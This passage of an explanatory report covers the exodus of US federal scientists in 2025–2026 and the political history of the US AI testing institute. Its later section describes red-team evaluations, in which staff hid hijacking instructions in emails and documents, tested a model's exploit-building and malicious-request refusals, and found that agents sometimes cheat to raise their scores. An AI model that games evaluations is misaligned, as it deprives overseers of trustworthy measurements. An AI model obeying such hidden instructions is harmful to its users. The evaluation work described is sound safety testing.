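Staffing at the two Agriculture Department offices had recovered by then, at least in numbers. There is less evidence for other agencies, because the Union's count of EPA scientists ended in 2020. In 2022, 53% of EPA respondents said the agency had become better able to recruit scientists, but 59% of respondents across all six agencies had noticed departures, retirements or hiring freezes in the previous two years. At five of the six agencies, respondents chose staff shortages as the greatest barrier to science-based decisions, ahead of political influence.

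GAO made eight recommendations to the Agriculture Department, including that it measure the results of any reorganisation and involve employees in planning it. GAO still listed all eight as open in March 2025, when far more employees were already leaving the government.

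## The loss of US government scientists in 2025 and 2026

During Trump's first term, the EPA lost scientists while NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) gained them. In 2025, the first year of his second term, all three lost at least a fifth of their staff. Several prominent scientists said they resigned because officials had interfered with their work. But thousands of others left while the government was freezing recruitment, paying people to resign and preparing layoffs. Personnel records do not show how much interference contributed to their departures.

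### How many left

Jeffrey Mervis, a reporter for *Science*, found that more than 10,000 scientists with doctorates left federal employment in 2025. *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, an article on environmental health research that cites his analysis, reports that some agencies lost about 11 of these scientists for each one they hired. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences, with or without a doctorate, fell by 12% between 2024 and 2025, after falling by 8% over the previous 26 years.

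The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, gives a much larger figure of nearly 118,000, but this covers all staff lost from science-related agencies, including park rangers and forest firefighters, not just scientists. Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026) reports that about 726,000 people still worked at these agencies, so they had lost about 14% of their staff, not much more than the 12% lost by the government as a whole. Part of the drop is probably seasonal, because the Partnership compared September 2024 with February 2026, and the parks and forests employ many people only in summer.

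The most complete official figures are in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) by the GAO, the congressional auditor that had examined the Kansas City relocation. Twenty-two large agencies reported their staff numbers, departures and hires to the GAO. The table covers all employees, and its last column shows the ratio of departures to hires for the year.

| | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change | Departures per hire |
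|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 1,719 | 1,161 | −32% | 15 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 16,990 | 12,956 | −24% | 10 |
| NASA | 17,999 | 14,267 | −21% | 11 |
| Health and Human Services | 93,035 | 74,795 | −20% | 7 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,903 | 2,477 | −15% | 8 |
| Housing and Urban Development | 8,090 | 5,625 | −30% | 14 |
| Treasury | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26% | 8 |
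| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11% | 3 |

The Treasury and the housing department do hardly any safety research, yet both lost a larger share of their staff than the EPA. NASA lost nearly as large a share as the EPA, although few politicians object to most of what it finds. In Trump's first term, the EPA shrank while other agencies grew, which suggested a cause specific to the EPA. The 2025 figures show no such contrast and look like the result of a general effort to shrink the government that spared a few favoured departments, such as Homeland Security, which lost under 1% of its staff.

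Interference could still have added to the losses at particular agencies. The official figures cannot show whether it did, because they do not record which scientists worked on contested subjects. Even with that information, departures from the EPA would be hard to interpret, because the agency announced in July 2025 that it would close its research office. Toxicologists there had reason to fear for their jobs whether or not anyone had interfered with their findings.

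The date of a count also greatly affects the result. Zhang first put NASA's loss at 12% as of the end of 2025. A month later the figure was 24%, because staff who had agreed to resign in 2025 had only just come off the payroll.

### Mostly voluntary, on paper

On 28 January 2025 the government offered most of its employees a deal known as the deferred resignation programme. Those who agreed to resign could stop working and keep their salary and benefits until 30 September. The government also dismissed many new employees who were still on probation, told agencies to plan large layoffs, and stopped most hiring.

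Layoffs account for few of the departures. GAO found that 34% of the nearly 378,000 people who left the 22 agencies during the year had taken the deferred resignation deal, and another 46% had resigned or retired in the ordinary way. Agencies laid off 1.7% and dismissed 1.8% during probation. These shares omit the US Agency for International Development, which did not supply data and shrank from 4,895 people to 258. Including it would raise the number of layoffs, but they would still be a small share of departures.

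The overwhelming majority of departures were voluntary, according to Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles the government's personnel policy. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) reports that he put the year's total at about 317,000, of which 24,000 were involuntary and 129,000 were routine attrition. By his count, about two in five of those who left would have gone in any year.

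Kupor is right that most people were not forced out, but "voluntary" covers very different decisions. A 63-year-old chemist might have taken the deal because she already planned to retire that autumn, a younger colleague because he expected to be laid off with less money, and a third because her manager had shelved her report. All three would appear in the records as deferred resignations. Paying people to leave, like a better outside job offer, should also first attract those with only a weak reason to stay, whatever they think about freedom to publish.

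Zhang found that the deal accounted for 63% of departures at NASA but less than 20% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and at NOAA, the weather and ocean agency. Agencies made the offer in different numbers of rounds, and many NOAA staff retired instead, so the lower share at the NIH doesn't show that its scientists left for reasons other than money.

The NIH was also the only science agency with substantial layoffs. It laid off 807 people, of whom 340 worked in contracting and programme management and only 71 in general health science. KFF Health News' *Six Federal Scientists Run Out by Trump Talk About the Work* reports that the agency lost about 4,400 people in total, roughly four in five of whom retired, quit, moved to another job or reached the end of an appointment. The 807 would make up most of the remaining fifth, so the two sources are consistent. Laid-off scientists were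 therefore a small minority of those who left the NIH.

A change in record-keeping has made dismissals harder to trace. In its figures for the year to March 2025, OPM moved dismissals for discipline or poor performance into a category called "other separation", which also includes deaths. The Partnership for Public Service objected in *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* that agencies had used these dismissals to remove probationary staff. The figures no longer show how many people were dismissed for these reasons, let alone whether an agency got rid of a troublesome scientist by calling her work poor.

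Interference may also discourage people from applying for government jobs, but the hiring freeze would hide any such effect. At the science agencies Zhang examined, new staff made up no more than 2% of the workforce in 2025, and the freeze would have kept that share low however many people wanted to work there.

### Kevin Hall and the food study

Personnel records therefore don't show how many scientists left because of interference. The remaining evidence is testimony from people who said why they left. The clearest case is that of Kevin Hall, the NIH's leading researcher on ultra-processed foods, who announced in April 2025 that he was retiring early. CBS News' *RFK Jr. aides accused of censoring NIH's top ultra-processed food scientist* gives his account and the government's reply.

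Hall had led an influential clinical trial in which people ate more calories when given ultra-processed food. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, also often criticised such foods. Hall's team then tested whether ultra-processed foods are addictive in the way drugs are. Addictive drugs cause an outsized release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The team found no such response to the foods, which suggests that people overeat them for more complicated reasons.

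Hall said the health department stopped him from speaking directly to a *New York Times* reporter about the study. He answered in writing, and he said officials edited the answers and sent them without his consent, while a spokesman played down the results to the reporter. He also said officials barred him from presenting his research at a conference and told him to either accept their edits to a paper he had written with outside scientists or take his name off it.

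The department denied editing his answers and accused him of making false claims. It said that NIH scientists continued to give interviews "through written responses or other means". That reply does not contradict his complaint that he could not speak to the reporter himself, and it does not address what he said about the conference and the paper. His account of the edited answers is uncorroborated.

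If Hall is right, this was political subordination, because officials would probably not have played down a study that found the foods as addictive as cocaine. Unlike in most earlier cases, the officials wanted more evidence of danger. Kennedy's aides apparently objected to a result that weakened a warning, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had removed warnings from reports on reactors.

Weeks before he left, Hall wrote to the agency's leadership asking to discuss his concerns, and received no answer. By leaving, he lost access to a hospital ward where researchers can control everything that volunteers eat for weeks. Susan Mayne, a former head of food safety at the Food and Drug Administration, told CBS News that few places besides the NIH have one. Food research may therefore lose more than one scientist's work if nobody who stays wants to run the next trial.

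### Leaving the National Institutes of Health

In January 2026 a group of NIH scientists wrote in an opinion article that they had resigned in protest at the administration's political use of science. KFF Health News interviewed six former NIH scientists, including two from that group, Sylvia Chou and Alexa Romberg. All six said they had left years earlier than planned, but their reasons differed.

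Chou worked at the National Cancer Institute on how people communicate about health, including on social media. In KFF Health News' *The People — And Research — Lost in the NIH Exodus*, she said she left because the work was "no longer based on facts or truth". Romberg oversaw research on preventing tobacco addiction, much of which ended when the government cancelled the grants. This was safety research, but the government was cancelling grants on many subjects at the time, and her account doesn't show that anybody objected to the studies' findings.

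Jennifer Troyer led a division that reviewed and oversaw grants for research on the human genome. She decided to leave in August 2025, on the day Trump signed an order that let political appointees review funding decisions and banned grants that promote "anti-American values". She was reacting to a rule about future grants before it had affected any of her studies. Gailmard and Patty's model would predict this of an expert who learns that she will have less say over the work she knows best.

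The other reasons for leaving were more mundane. Marc Ernstoff, a cancer physician, described a hostile workplace but also said the agency had refused to let him work remotely. Philip Stewart, who studied ticks in Montana, retired two years early because staff cuts and travel delays had stalled his work on how far Lyme disease had spread. Kennedy had called Lyme disease a priority, so the government had good reason to want Stewart's findings, but it lost him through disorganisation.

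Journalists chose these six people, so their accounts cannot show how common each reason was among the 4,400. But only some of them described interference with science, and none described, as Hall did, officials suppressing a particular finding. Political subordination in the strict sense may have been fairly rare, even among scientists who blamed the administration for their departure.

Other scientists protested and stayed. In June 2025 hundreds of NIH staff backed a public letter, the Bethesda Declaration (Woodward and Ellgren, 2025, *Hundreds of NIH scientists pen letter criticizing Trump's deep cuts*). A year later dozens of current and former employees signed a second letter saying that the concerns in the first had "only deepened". The health department answered that the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, was open to meeting the authors and considered disagreement a healthy part of science,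 according to Federal News Network.

Stewart said the advice among those who kept quiet was to keep your head down below the trench line. Officials had removed references to minorities and health equity from NIH-funded research and had temporarily forbidden staff to communicate with anyone outside the agency. A scientist in that position might well drop a sensitive topic before anyone told her to. Nearly a third of EPA respondents admitted to doing this with climate change in 2018, but the NIH accounts are individual stories and give no comparable figure.

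### The vaccine officials

The best-known resignations of 2025 were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June Kennedy dismissed every member of the outside committee that advises the agency on who should get which vaccines, saying it was full of conflicts of interest. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the new members included several vaccine sceptics, one of whom took charge of a group on COVID-19 vaccines.

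Susan Monarez, Trump's choice to run the CDC, clashed with Kennedy over vaccine policy. In late August Kennedy wanted her to leave, and the White House fired her when she refused to resign. Her lawyers said she had refused to rubber-stamp his directives, according to CIDRAP's *CDC director fired after she 'refused to rubber-stamp' Kennedy's vaccine directives*. Three senior officials resigned at once: Debra Houry, the chief medical officer; Demetre Daskalakis, who led the centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases; and Daniel Jernigan, who led the centre for emerging infections. Jennifer Layden, the head of public health data, had stepped down earlier that week.

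KFF Health News' *Senior CDC Officials Resign After Monarez’s Ouster, Citing Concerns Over Scientific Independence* reports that the four officials cited growing political interference in the agency's science, especially on vaccines. Daskalakis, the most specific of the four, wrote that he could not serve while the government used the agency to produce "policies and materials that do not reflect scientific reality". In a message to his staff, published by Inside Medicine, he blamed the "weaponizing of public health".

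His phrase covers both policies and materials. If a health secretary accepts that a vaccine is safe but declines to recommend it for healthy children, that is policy override, however unwise. If he has the agency tell parents that the vaccine is more dangerous than the agency's scientists believe, he has subordinated the research. Daskalakis alleged both. The sceptics on the new committee make the charge of subordination more plausible, but his letter did not list the statements he considered false.

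These four were managers, some of whom oversaw the work of thousands of scientists without running studies themselves. Bolton and colleagues found that senior career officials are the most likely to leave when at odds with a president. Senior officials can also find another job and an audience more easily. Staff lined the street outside the agency's Atlanta headquarters to applaud three of them as they left, and most of those staff went back to work.

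The staff of the National Bureau of Standards got their director back in 1953, but the resignations at the CDC did not bring Monarez back or change Kennedy's policy. Sinclair Weeks was defending one small company's battery powder, while vaccines had been central to Kennedy's public life for two decades. Weeks also needed the Bureau's weapons scientists to stay. The government in 2025 was paying people to leave, so a threat to resign had little effect.

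### The administration's case

The health department denied that it was driving out good scientists. Its spokeswoman, Emily Hilliard, told KFF Health News that "a major reset was overdue" and that the department had shifted from "ideological agendas" to research based on evidence. She also said the cuts returned staffing to its level before the pandemic. That is roughly true of the NIH, which had about 17,700 employees in 2019 and about 17,100 after the cuts. But this was also the agency's smallest staff in at least two decades, and its 2026 budget of $48.7 billion was not reduced. The NIH now has fewer people to award and oversee the money, and Troyer's division lost about two-thirds of its staff.

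In May 2025 Trump signed an order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that requires federal science to be reproducible and transparent, to state its uncertainties and to accept negative results. The order says earlier administrations broke such rules, for example by letting a teachers' union influence CDC guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic. Few scientists would object to the standards themselves, and the complaint about schools was about political interference. Hall's study was the kind of negative result the order says agencies should accept, but he had resigned a month before the order was signed.

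Scientists objected mainly to how the order would work, because it put political appointees in charge of investigating breaches and returned agencies to the scientific integrity policies they had on the day before Biden took office. Respondents to the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2022 survey had feared that reversal. An appointee who dislikes a finding can now say that the study didn't state its uncertainties properly. Scott Pruitt had used a similar argument about chlorpyrifos without such an order. Most studies have some uncertainty, so the rule gives little protection unless the person applying it is impartial.

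### Making scientists easier to dismiss

In early June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 career employees into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. They lost the right to appeal to an independent board against dismissal, suspension or demotion, so agencies can remove them much more easily. The Office of Personnel Management had at first expected to move about 50,000. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) lists some of the science posts, including two deputy directors at the NIH who oversee research inside and outside the agency.

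The government argues that a senior official who helps make policy but cannot realistically be removed can obstruct what voters elected a president to do. Kupor said the new category keeps merit-based hiring and whistleblower protection while applying the standards of most American workplaces. The rule forbids loyalty tests and political discrimination. As noted earlier, Gailmard and Patty's model lends the government's argument some support.

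The argument for reclassification is much stronger for employees who write policy than for those who measure how toxic a chemical is. Scientific American's *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists* found "epidemiologist" and "toxicologist" among the affected job titles. It cites an estimate by the Union of Concerned Scientists that up to 816 of the posts, about a tenth, involve independent scientific work. The Union opposes the change, and its figure is an upper limit. But the Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* also concluded from job advertisements that the category extends well beyond policy to legal, finance and personnel work.

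An official can now dismiss a scientist in the new category rather than push her to quit by taking away her staff or moving her office. The ban on political discrimination may be hard to enforce, because an employee who cannot appeal to the board has fewer places to show that the stated reason for her dismissal was false. Employees and unions are challenging the change in court.

If the category lasts, it may mainly affect the people who stay. An epidemiologist who could lose her job at short notice has less reason to spend three years on one agency's records and more reason to word her conclusions carefully. It is too early to see either effect in departures.

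Recruitment had begun to recover slightly by then. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an analysis of how many posts agencies had refilled. OPM disputed the findings but pointed out that, on the same figures, agencies had not replaced about 85% of those who left under the programs. According to Scientific American, the administration also introduced a political loyalty questionnaire for new federal employees in 2025. Kupor has denied that his policies amount to a litmus test, but such a questionnaire would tend to deter the applicants who most value independence.

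### What young scientists planned

Most American scientists work outside the government, but many of those at universities depend on federal grants. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed people at the start of such careers. The three economists had assembled a sample of 2,466 biomedical laboratories to study how scientists manage them. When they interviewed experienced postdocs early in 2025, the conversations kept turning to the government's new policies.

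A short questionnaire went to more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs in March 2025. Respondents answered each of its three questions twice, once "for now" and once for "six months ago", according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*. The 916 people who replied, about 7% of those invited, came from 770 laboratories at 134 institutions.

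| | Six months earlier, as recalled | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied with or neutral about having done a PhD | 92% | 76% |

The first column depends on memory, and people who were angry in March may have remembered the previous September as happier than it was, which would exaggerate the fall in satisfaction. The economists had an unusually good check on this, because about a quarter of respondents had answered the satisfaction question before the end of 2024, as part of the original study. The economists found no sign that these respondents remembered themselves as more satisfied than they had said they were at the time.

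However, the check covers only the question about the PhD, and people could remember their satisfaction correctly but their plans badly. It also cannot correct for who replied, and a postdoc who had just lost a grant had more reason to fill in the form than one whose work was going well. The falls of 22 and 21 points are good evidence of what happened to the plans of these 916 people, but weaker evidence about the other 12,000.

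The survey's timing may also have affected its results. *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions* reports that the University of Pennsylvania imposed a campus-wide hiring freeze on 10 March, and that the University of California had frozen new faculty and staff searches by 19 March. Respondents who became less likely to stay in academia that month may have been reacting to the lack of jobs. Foreign students also had reason to worry about their visas. Either concern could have made people less likely to stay even if they did not expect anyone to suppress their findings, and the survey did not ask about suppression.

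### From plans to moves

In the same month, *Nature* published a poll in which 75% of responding scientists said they were considering leaving the United States. It became the most widely repeated figure of the year, and the Partnership for Public Service was still citing it in June 2026. Respondents were readers who chose to take part, so the poll attracted people with something to say about leaving. Azoulay and colleagues chose whom to invite, and 28% of those who replied did not say they were likely to stay, while 7% recalled feeling that way six months earlier. Part of the gap between 75% and 28% comes from the wording, because someone can consider leaving and still think they will probably stay.

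Both figures need to be compared with how many scientists normally leave. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the addresses on later papers to trace people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities from 1980 to 2019. About 10% were publishing from another country five years after graduating, and 25% after 15 years. Relative to the number of foreign graduates, these rates have barely changed in decades. They are lower in biology and the health sciences, where fewer than 20% left within 15 years.

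The 93% of young biomedical scientists who remembered expecting to stay were probably a little optimistic. Based on past rates, more than 7% of the group would eventually have left, so the rise to 28% who are unsure is a smaller change from normal than it first appears. The comparison is inexact because many postdocs in American laboratories took their doctorates abroad, and Shvadron and colleagues counted only people who kept publishing.

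Other countries tried to recruit American scientists. In May 2025 the European Commission announced €500 million over three years to attract researchers. Aix-Marseille University in France had already offered about 20 posts to scientists who felt threatened in the United States, and received nearly 300 applications. The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists, also got more applications from people based in the United States. An application is stronger evidence of willingness to move than an answer to a poll, because it takes weeks of work. But 300 applicants are few compared with the 10,000 doctoral scientists who left the federal government that year, and some of them were Europeans who might have gone home anyway. The small number of posts also limits how many can move.

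The United States still gets some benefit from a scientist's research after the scientist emigrates. Shvadron and colleagues looked at patents worldwide that cite these graduates' research. American patent owners made about 70% of the citations to work done before a scientist left and 50% of the citations to work done afterwards. The destination country's share rose only from 2% to 10%. American companies can read papers written abroad as easily as those written at home, but regulators would find it harder to replace a toxicologist who knew their confidential files.

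In the past, graduates who stayed in the United States published slightly more in their first five years than those who left, and other scientists cited their papers more often. If political pressure is now driving people out, that pattern could reverse, because the best scientists have the most offers abroad. Such a change would show up in the affiliations on papers, but a postdoc who moved to France in late 2025 may not publish from there until 2027 or later.

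## The US government's AI testing institute, 2023–2026

The US government's AI testing institute was small and little more than a year old when Trump returned to office, while most of the agencies that lost scientists in 2025 were large and decades old. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute within NIST, whose director an earlier commerce secretary had tried to remove over a battery additive. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Between April and November 2026 the institute lost two directors, largely stopped publishing its results and, according to press reports, began answering informally to the White House.

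### What the institute tests

The institute's staff measure what AI models can do and how easily people can misuse them. They focus on abilities that could threaten national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping make biological or chemical weapons.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the work. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In one test, the staff gave the model a copy of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with a known flaw in it. The model had to build the most powerful attack it could on that flaw. The test covers 41 such flaws.

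The table compares GLM-5.2 with two models from the American company Anthropic (Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). All scores are percentages.

| | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking flaws in Chrome's software | 21 | 57 | 38 | 41 |
| Solving hacking puzzles | 39 | 66 | 48 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 42 | 80 | 61 | 78 |
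| Fixing reported software faults (public test) | 75 | 90 | 87 | 81 |

A model can do well on a public test because its training data included the answers. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public software test but by 19 on the private one, which the institute's staff wrote. The two tests measure different skills, so the wider gap does not prove that the public score was inflated. The developer, Z.ai, had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the institute found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

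The staff also combined the results into a single scale, on which a gap of d points between two models means

odds of the better model solving a task = odds of the other model × 10^(d/400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better has 10-to-1 odds of solving it, or about 91%. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model six months older than it. On cyber tasks alone, it matched an Anthropic model four months older.

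A less skilled tester could have got much of this wrong. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a particular wording that Z.ai recommends. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step. The staff also tried to hijack it by hiding instructions in emails and documents that it had to read, and none of 31 publicly known attacks worked. However, the institute had built software that keeps adapting an attack to the model, because fixed tests often make models look safer than they are, according to slides from NIST (2026).

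AI agents, which carry out long tasks without human prompting, are even harder to test. The institute's researchers found that agents sometimes cheat to raise their scores. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies these tests, told the Associated Press that a tester who looks only at the final answer can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

The institute also needs good staff because AI companies work with it voluntarily. Some give it early access to their models and let its staff break the usual terms of service to look for weaknesses. In return, the companies get the results in confidence. They would have little reason to continue if the institute found only problems that their own staff had already noticed. In March 2026 NIST asked its outside advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

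### Recruits on probation

Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024. Two months later, the Commerce Department added five people to the institute's leadership, as FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reported. The best-known researcher among them, Paul Christiano, had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people intend. He became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of the most advanced models. According to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024), NIST was short of money and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out Biden's executive order on AI.

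Kelly negotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* quotes her as "confident that AISI's future is bright". She did not allege interference, and senior officials commonly leave when the presidency changes party. Her exit is therefore weak evidence of political subordination, although it left the institute without its founding director while the new administration decided what to do with it.

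The institute's other staff soon had reason to worry about their own jobs. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) described a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. Most people on probation are recent hires, whom the government can dismiss easily. According to *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, nearly everyone at the institute was on probation because it was so new. Carrying out the plan in full would have removed almost all of the institute's staff.

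The figure of 497 is the number of dismissals planned, not the number carried out. Hyperdimensional wrote that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition", and that the government had revised its memo to say it was not directing agencies to dismiss probationary staff. The plan covered a whole category of employees across NIST, including staff working on subsidies for computer chip factories, so it was not a response to anything the institute had found. Frazier compared the 497 with the 205 people who received doctorates in AI in 2022, but the comparison exaggerates the threatened loss of AI expertise, since many of the 497 were not AI researchers.

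The plan may still have harmed recruitment. Frazier warned that AI experts who had considered government work might reconsider because the jobs looked insecure. Job insecurity would deter applicants whether or not they cared about freedom to publish, so a fall in applications in 2025 would not show that anybody feared interference with findings.

### A narrower mission

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to NIST slides (2025), the institute was to become the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. Lutnick also wanted it to compare American models with foreign ones and to take on a task outside safety research, opposing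 foreign regulation of American technology.

Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, criticised the change because it moved the institute away from working with universities and civil society. But the narrowing had begun earlier, while Biden was still president. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Oduro recalled asking NIST in November 2023 to consider concerns such as bias and discrimination in all its planned working groups. NIST did not do so, and it turned a proposed group on society and technology into one on safety and security.

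An elected government can decide what a testing agency works on, so changing the agency's mission is not in itself subordination, but dropping a line of testing to avoid the results would be. The renamed institute kept its tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks, the ones most likely to embarrass American AI companies. In his AI plan of July 2025, Trump did tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The guide contains advice rather than findings, but NIST staff would have seen from the instruction which subjects were unwelcome.

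The change probably hurt the institute's researchers less than its new name suggests. Hyperdimensional noted that most of them worried about catastrophic risks rather than bias or misinformation, though many in Washington assumed the opposite. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Four days in charge

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the institute. Transformer reported that the White House had him removed after four days. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cited a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic.

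The government was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says some officials thought the dispute led to the removal.

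Hostility to Anthropic explains Burns's removal better than a general concern about conflicts of interest does. There was a reasonable argument against appointing him, since the director would oversee tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors, and the government might not trust a former employee to be impartial about a company it was fighting. But agencies usually deal with such conflicts by keeping the official out of decisions about a former employer. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, as had Christiano, whom the White House left in place. Even the dispute with Anthropic had limits, since the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos Preview.

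Excluding Burns more closely resembles the China Initiative than political subordination of research, because a researcher cannot escape suspicion about a past employer by changing topic. It did not subordinate any research, since Burns had not had time to publish or suppress anything at the institute. The damage to recruitment could be serious because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and their former employees are among the people best able to test them. An Anthropic researcher thinking of joining the institute would now have to consider that officials might dismiss her within a week.

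The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run a large research agency, the Energy Department's Office of Science, during Trump's first term. The department had therefore not simply replaced an expert with a party loyalist.

### The order to stop publishing

In May 2026 the institute announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The Journal reported that White House officials told the institute to remove it while Trump's new executive order on AI was being prepared.

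Trump signed that order on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains. Participation is voluntary. The order also directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The institute had been doing similar work since the Biden administration, and some officials complained that Trump was giving its job to another group.

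A week later, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out the order. Its staff could still test models and share results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* calls the instruction a pause, which came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

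Those concerns give the government a serious argument for secrecy. Companies can give the institute versions of their models with some safeguards switched off, so that its staff can measure what the models can do. Outsiders cannot test those versions. A detailed report could show a criminal which model to steal, or which kind of request its safeguards fail to block. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) quotes the order as saying that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations". The institute's access also makes its results unusually valuable to the public, because no outside laboratory can easily replace them.

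The Journal's sources said some officials also saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for a bigger part in testing. Other officials resented it, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve the institute's role. The White House replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt. In a letter of 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that publishing results helps other researchers develop better tests and alerts American businesses to unsafe Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, in which the institute had reported security weaknesses. Budd accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure and did not object to classified testing by the NSA. He wanted the two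 agencies to work together, with the institute publishing what it safely could.

### An assessment published after the halt

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. The institute finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The halt was therefore incomplete or had temporarily lifted.

The most likely explanation is that officials treated Chinese models differently. Under Trump's 2025 AI plan, the government was to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate, and this one showed that American companies were still ahead. Keeping the results secret would also have protected little, since anyone could download GLM-5.2 and test it. Budd's letter may have helped, although there is no evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

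Even so, the published assessment is hard to reconcile with a strict security rule. It includes hacking scores for three American models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, tested with some safeguards disabled. A foreign government could not learn how to attack anything from a score of 57%, but it could compare the scores to see which model is most worth stealing. If officials could safely publish those scores in July, they could probably have published similar summaries of other American models.

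This makes political subordination possible but does not establish it. The June instruction reportedly covered all the institute's assessments, which suggests that officials were not reacting to a particular result. They may then have made an exception for a finding they liked. Showing subordination would require evidence that they held back a comparable assessment because it was unfavourable, such as one showing that a Chinese model had overtaken the American ones.

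The institute reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that it seemed more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese models, so the assessment was not simply propaganda. A researcher who worked on the assessment could reasonably feel that she had been able to report what she found, at least about this model.

No comparable assessment seems to have followed. In late November the institute's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed GLM-5.2 under news and updates and still tasked the institute with leading "unclassified evaluations" of risky capabilities. Unclassified results need not be made public, but the security argument for withholding them is weaker than for classified ones.

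### Fall resigns

Chris Fall resigned in July 2026, after about three months. He does not appear to have given a public reason. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. But the department's statement in April, as Mitchell quoted it, simply called him the institute's next director. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, also became acting head of the institute. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

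Transformer's account of that summer suggests one reason a director might have become frustrated. The Trump administration made Anthropic suspend foreign access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute seems to have tested the models days before they went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on their capabilities. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. It described the institute as "sidelined" rather than under threat.

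If officials accepted the institute's findings but restricted the models for other reasons, that was policy override, and it could still have given Fall and his staff less reason to stay. But no public evidence connects his resignation to the decision on Anthropic's models or to the halt on publishing.

### Closer to the White House

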